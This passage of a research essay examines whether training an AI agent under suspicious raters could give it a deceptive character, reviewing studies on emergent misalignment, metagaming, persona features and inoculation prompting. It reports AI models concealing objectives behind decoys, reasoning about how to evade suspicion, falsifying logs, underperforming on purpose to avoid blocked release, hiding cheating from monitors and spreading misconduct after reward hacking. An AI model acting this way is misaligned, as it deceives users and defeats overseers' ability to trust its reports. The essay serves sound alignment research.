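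In these tests, the model could read its secret objectives in the prompt. A fault that comes from training may be harder for a model to describe. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents an adapter that makes models report what fine-tuning has taught them. One stage of the adapter's training favours accurate reports over invented ones. A model trained to exploit the biases of reward models reported those biases eight times as often with the adapter as without it. The adapter also worked on kinds of behaviour that were absent from its training.

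### Is a trained habit of disclosure honest?

One could object that a model's reasons for disclosing its faults don't matter, so long as the disclosures are accurate. People learn to be honest partly through praise and punishment, and we don't usually call them dishonest because of it. If an agent correctly reports every skipped test, wherever it works and whoever asks, its users have what they wanted. Its reports aren't performed transparency by the definition used here, because they depend on the facts.

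A developer sees only some of an agent's reports. An agent that has learned to report its faults and one that has learned to settle its rater's doubts may behave identically as long as someone checks every log. They would differ when nobody can check, or when admitting something harmless would satisfy the rater as well as admitting the real fault. The question of motive is therefore about what the agent will do in those cases.

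Li and colleagues tested something close to the second case. They gave models a decoy, an innocent secondary objective to mention if questioning became awkward. The trained GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 10 to 32% of trials, and in three of the four tasks it revealed as much of the real objective as before. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 without this training, giving it the first words of a confession to complete. It revealed everything when it had no decoy, but when it had one, it mentioned the decoy in 97 to 100% of trials and, in three of the four tasks, revealed 40 to 48% less about the real objective. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But it does show that a model prompted to confess can admit to the decoy and reveal less about its real objective.

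A developer could independently vary whether the agent really skipped a test and whether the user sounds doubtful. If the agent's admissions depend on whether it skipped the test and hardly at all on the user's tone, the habit can fairly be called honest. Claude 1.3 would have failed this experiment badly. The developer should repeat it with the agent's log hidden from the user, since an agent that admits faults only when someone could discover them would otherwise pass.

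## Whether guarded answers teach a deceptive character

Training with suspicious raters could give an agent the deceptive character they suspected, so that it deceives people in situations its training never covered. This is the strongest sense in which suspicion might "instill" deception, and the evidence for it is the least direct.

### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gives the main reason to expect such a change. A language model that learns to predict text also learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional. According to the theory, post-training selects and refines the character that speaks as the assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about who that character is. If the model learns to give a certain answer to a prompt, characters likely to give that answer become stronger and the others weaker.

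Researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then also claimed that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, so the training seems to have made the assistant act as if it lived then.

Marks and colleagues apply the theory to a case close to guarded answers. If a user asks about instructions that the developer wants kept secret, the model could claim not to know them or say that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is untrue, so the theory predicts that training on it will favour a character more willing to lie. Marks and colleagues also warn against training models to deny having moral status, because the models might infer that the assistant believes it has moral status and is lying about it. The essay reports no experiment that tests either prediction.

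### How much a guarded answer reveals

Suppose that before training there is a 90% chance that the assistant is a careful, honest character and a 10% chance that it is a concealing one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Training on one guarded answer multiplies the odds of the concealing character by

P(guarded answer | concealing) / P(guarded answer | careful and honest)

The table shows the resulting probability of the concealing character if the careful character gives guarded answers 40% of the time.

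| Guarded answers in training | Concealing character gives them 60% of the time | 40% of the time | 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 46% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 87% | 10% | 0.01% |

Training on guarded answers therefore favours the concealing character over the careful one only if the concealing character gives them more often. If it gives them less often, perhaps because it prefers a confident lie, the same training makes the assistant more honest. The table treats each answer as independent evidence, but a thousand guarded answers to nearly identical questions provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones, so real changes would probably be slower.

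The result also depends on which other characters are available. Suppose the honest 90% is split equally between the careful character and a plain-spoken one. The plain-spoken character gives guarded answers only 10% of the time, while the careful and concealing characters each give them 40% of the time. Training on one guarded answer raises the probability of the concealing character from 10% to 15%, although its odds against the careful character don't change. With more guarded answers, its probability approaches 18%, because the plain-spoken character loses probability to both of the others.

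A suspicion penalty doesn't reward only guarded answers, because raters miss smooth lies too. If the reward acts as evidence about characters in the same way as it reweights answers, each character's new weight is proportional to

old weight × average of exp(λr) over the answers that character gives

Suppose one honest character gave all the true answers in the skipped-test example and one deceptive character gave all the false ones. The deceptive character's share would then equal the share of false answers, which fell under moderate pressure but ended above its starting level under strong pressure. If the model kept the same mix of characters when reporting on a budget, it would lie about the budget as often as it lied about the tests. So even if the theory is right, suspicion can weaken or strengthen a deceptive character, depending on how strong the pressure is and which lies the rater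 misses.

### Where the argument is weak

The claim that suspicion creates a deceptive character needs five steps:

1. A language model can give guarded answers in the voice of several characters, some honest and some not.
2. Suspicious raters give guarded answers more reward than plain ones.
3. Training on an answer strengthens the characters likely to give it.
4. **Weak step:** concealing characters give guarded answers more often than careful, honest ones do.
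5. The strengthened character also speaks in situations outside the training.

Step 4 is doubtful because many honest people write guardedly. Auditors, doctors and engineers routinely qualify their statements, and a model's training data includes a lot of their prose. It also includes evasive press releases and novels in which a guilty person chooses every word with care. Whether the model associates guarded writing more strongly with honesty or with deception probably depends on the prompt. If the agent's log records a skipped test, a report that avoids mentioning it looks like concealment. The same report would look like ordinary caution if the log were incomplete.

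The argument also depends on how the guarded answer is worded, and it is strongest when the answer is itself deceptive. If the agent knows that it skipped a test, "I can't confirm full coverage" is a false claim of ignorance, which is much better evidence of a concealing character than a refusal to comment.

Step 2 fails for some raters, since many mark down expressions of doubt. The evidence for steps 3 and 5 is better, but most of it comes from training on plainly bad conduct.

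### How suspicion could reach the model

The model normally receives only scores, so a rater's suspicious motive can affect it only by changing something it is trained on. The most direct way is by changing which answers the scores reinforce, as in the Bayesian example.

Another way is through the model's own reasoning about how it is graded. In March 2026, OpenAI described an increase in what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. The increase occurred during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model's reasoning mentioned that this might be such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader metagaming also increased on tests of engineering ability.

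In one task that tempted the model to falsify a log, it wrote in its chain of thought that a grader might classify the response to "decide if we circumvent suspicion or reveal misconduct". A model can therefore reason about a suspicious rater that its instructions never mention. If training rewards answers that follow such reasoning, they could be much stronger evidence of a concealing character than a guarded answer alone, because an honest character has little need to work out how to avoid suspicion.

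OpenAI didn't find that guarded answers had taught the model a deceptive character. None of the reasoning it examined came from a malicious persona, and the model showed no misconduct on a set of questions designed to reveal such a persona. In a task that asked the model to report its own earlier survey answers to a safety board, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misconduct ended close to where it began.

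The effects of later training varied by task. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or just stopped writing down the old ones. In a task where high scores would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct, mainly deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

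Suspicion can also appear directly in the prompt, for instance when a user accuses the assistant of hiding something. The effect of such an accusation on the assistant's character is hard to predict. An honest person might well respond guardedly, which would make a guarded answer weaker evidence of deception. But accused characters in fiction are often guilty, so the accusation itself could suggest a deceptive character.

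### Narrow misconduct that spreads

Betley and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that training on one kind of answer can change a model's wider behaviour. In early 2025, they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, with answers that contained security holes the users hadn't asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the prompts said the insecure code was for teaching.

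Later studies found the same effect with other models and subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained three models on narrow material about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside the training subject, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterward. The rate of misaligned answers varied a lot between questions and was usually highest on those about safety and harm, which most resembled the training material.

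These models learned by imitating examples, whereas a suspicion penalty gives only a score. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a score alone can make misconduct spread. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. Misconduct again spread to unrelated questions, and it was more common in a version of the model without safety training. The trained models' reasoning sometimes mentioned a persona other than the usual ChatGPT one, such as a "bad boy" persona.

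Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features, to find what had changed inside GPT-4o after training on bad answers. They named the most influential feature "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misbehave, and reducing it suppressed misconduct in the trained models. This is good evidence that, at least in this case, training strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned.

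Most of this training material was plainly insecure or wrong, so it doesn't show how training on harmless guarded answers would affect a model. Two experiments come closer to showing this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers were harmless, but the model became more likely to give misaligned answers elsewhere. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. So training on odd answers can change a model's behaviour in ways their content doesn't suggest.

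The other experiment used only correct answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on maths problems in which the user had already proposed the right solution. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and work through the steps. Because the user was always right, the examples were consistent both with confirming only correct solutions and with agreeing with everyone. After training, the model agreed with users who were wrong, both on the same kind of problem and on others.

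Guarded answers could be ambiguous in the same way. An agent whose guarded reports are accurate whenever a rater sees them might learn to state only what it has checked, or it might learn to say whatever avoids trouble. The Gemma result shows that a model can learn to agree too readily from true answers, though that is a narrower fault than a deceptive character.

### Cheating and deception

The skipped-test agent is closer to a model that cheats on coding tasks than to one that praises Nazis. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found no misconduct on their main test. But the models became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active. A test for malice could therefore miss a change in honesty, so OpenAI's failure to find a malicious persona in the metagaming study is less reassuring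 than it appears.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on cheating during reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misconduct spread beyond the cheating, and a model still misbehaved in some contexts after later safety training with human feedback. Rewriting the training prompts to permit the cheating substantially reduced the spread.

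These experiments varied the behavior that training reinforced or how the prompt framed it, but none varied a rater's suspicion. Any conclusion about suspicion therefore has to assume that reinforcing guarded answers affects a model in the same way as reinforcing insecure code, wrong advice or cheating.

### The same answers with a different prompt

Tan et al. and Wichers et al. both studied inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt requests the bad behaviour and later prompts don't. Tan et al. added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code, cheating and unusual tastes. In all three cases, this greatly reduced the spread of misconduct, although the models still learned the behaviour in the examples.

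The meaning of the added prompt mattered. A prompt that said the code often contained subtle errors also worked, but one with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the bad behaviour, such as a request to answer in English, also worked poorly. Small changes in wording sometimes mattered a lot. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented excessive agreement much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

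Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the technique changes what an answer implies about the assistant. Writing insecure code suggests malice if nobody asked for it, but only obedience if somebody did. They compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

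Both explanations suggest that guarded answers will do little harm if the model already gives them for honest reasons, because they are then neither surprising nor good evidence of concealment. They also suggest that a developer who expects suspicious ratings could tell the agent during training to report only what it has verified, so that it would be following instructions when it gave guarded answers. This might not be safe if those answers were false, because the instruction wouldn't explain why the agent lied.

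As a side effect, training with the added prompts made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked to. Both groups trained their models only by imitation of examples, but Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues had success with reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a suspicion penalty normally operates.

### A habit tied to context

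Training might teach a model a habit that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data, rather than a new character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These answers went beyond poisoned recipes, so the model had learned something fairly general that it showed only in certain contexts.

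Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Even with 5%, this cue produced some misconduct. Wang and colleagues had found that the toxic persona feature also became more active at 5%, before their tests detected any misconduct.

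Later training can remove most of the effect. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce misconduct to 0.1% on their usual questions. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conduct, its misconduct rate with the coding cue was only 0.41%, though that was still about ten times the rate without the cue.

Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues that trigger the trained behavior. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned answers that matched Hitler's biography under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models nearly always said they were Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. By analogy, if a model learns misleading answers in conversations where users tell it not to lie, that warning might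 later prompt deception. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow such cues by training on clean examples alongside a range of other prompts, including direct negations of the inoculation prompt.

In the experiment most relevant to honesty, models learned from confident, obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, paired with a prompt that asked for such answers. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers, it gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time with that exact prompt, and never with a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. When it learned from another model's wrong answers, the rate with the exact prompt was 21.6%. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, which might limit how far misalignment spreads, although learning from its own answers did little to limit it in a Qwen model.

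Dubiński and colleagues call these patterns "conditional personas", so whether a behaviour counts as a habit or a character depends partly on how widely it appears. An agent under a suspicion penalty might be honest about budgets and medical records but deceptive whenever someone asks about tests. This would still be a serious fault in an agent used mainly to write code.

### No change of character

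Alternatively, the assistant's character might not change at all. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible that post-training adds something like a content filter, which changes the assistant's wording but not its aims. A suspicion penalty might simply teach a model to leave out phrases that worry raters. When OpenAI penalised incriminating reasoning, its coding agent hid its cheating, but either such a filter or a character that hides things could have caused this.

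There is also some evidence that a model can learn caution without harmful side effects, since the Llama model trained to abstain on uncertain factual questions didn't become overcautious in mathematics. But that experiment didn't measure lying, so it can't rule out a change in honesty.

How much the model's character changes probably depends on whether the guarded answers are true. Rewarding false denials is similar to rewarding insecure code or wrong advice, and the deception seems likely to spread somewhat, at least to similar contexts. There is no comparable evidence that rewarding guarded answers that are true and that an honest model already gives makes the model deceptive elsewhere.

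### An experiment that varies the suspicion

Testing the claim directly would require several copies of one model that is reliably honest at the start. Each copy would do the same coding tasks, earn the same reward for completing them, and then report on its work. The copies would differ only in who rates the reports:

- A neutral rater makes no deduction for suspicion.
- A suspicious rater, who can't see the agent's log, deducts points from reports that seem deceptive.
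- A shuffled rater makes the same deductions as the suspicious one but assigns them at random among the reports on the same task.

The shuffled rater makes deductions of the same number and size, but assigns them without regard to what the reports say. If the copies trained with it change as much as those trained with the suspicious rater, the cause is noise or the training algorithm rather than a pattern in the suspicion. The experimenters should compare the copies after equal amounts of training and again when they perform equally well on the tasks, because otherwise one copy might seem more deceptive only because it is more capable.

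Ordinary training would reinforce any lies the suspicious rater missed, so a rise in lying in other settings might come from those lies rather than from guarded answers. A second version of the experiment should therefore check every report against the log and discard false or misleading ones before each update. If the model still became more deceptive in other settings, the cause would be training on guarded answers that were true.

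The tests would use tasks unlike those in training, such as explaining an overspent budget or summarising a medical record with a missing result. The experimenters would know what information the model had for each task. They would count false statements and misleading omissions separately from guarded wording, since a cautious style could spread without making the model less honest. Some prompts would contain cues from training, such as a coding format or a question about tests, and others would not. The table shows what each account predicts for the suspicious rater's copies compared with the neutral rater's.

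| Account | Deception in new settings without cues | Deception in new settings with cues |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive character | Rises | Rises |
| A habit tied to context | No change | Rises |
| No change of character | No change | No change |

If the neutral copies deceived in 2% of answers and the suspicious ones in 4%, about 1,140 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But answers from one trained copy show only what happened in that training run. In the Hitler experiment, some copies claimed the name in 90% of replies to one prompt and others never did, though only their random starting conditions differed. So each rater would need several training runs, probably ten or more.

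Before training, the experimenters could also measure the weak step in the argument. They would show the starting model a log with a skipped test and ask it to report first as a careful, honest engineer and then as an employee hiding a mistake. The ratio of guarded answers in the two roles would estimate the ratio in the Bayesian example. Similar measurements have predicted the effects of training with some success. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that brought out a bad behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. If the employee role produced guarded answers much more often, but training on them didn't increase deception anywhere, the persona selection model's prediction would be wrong.
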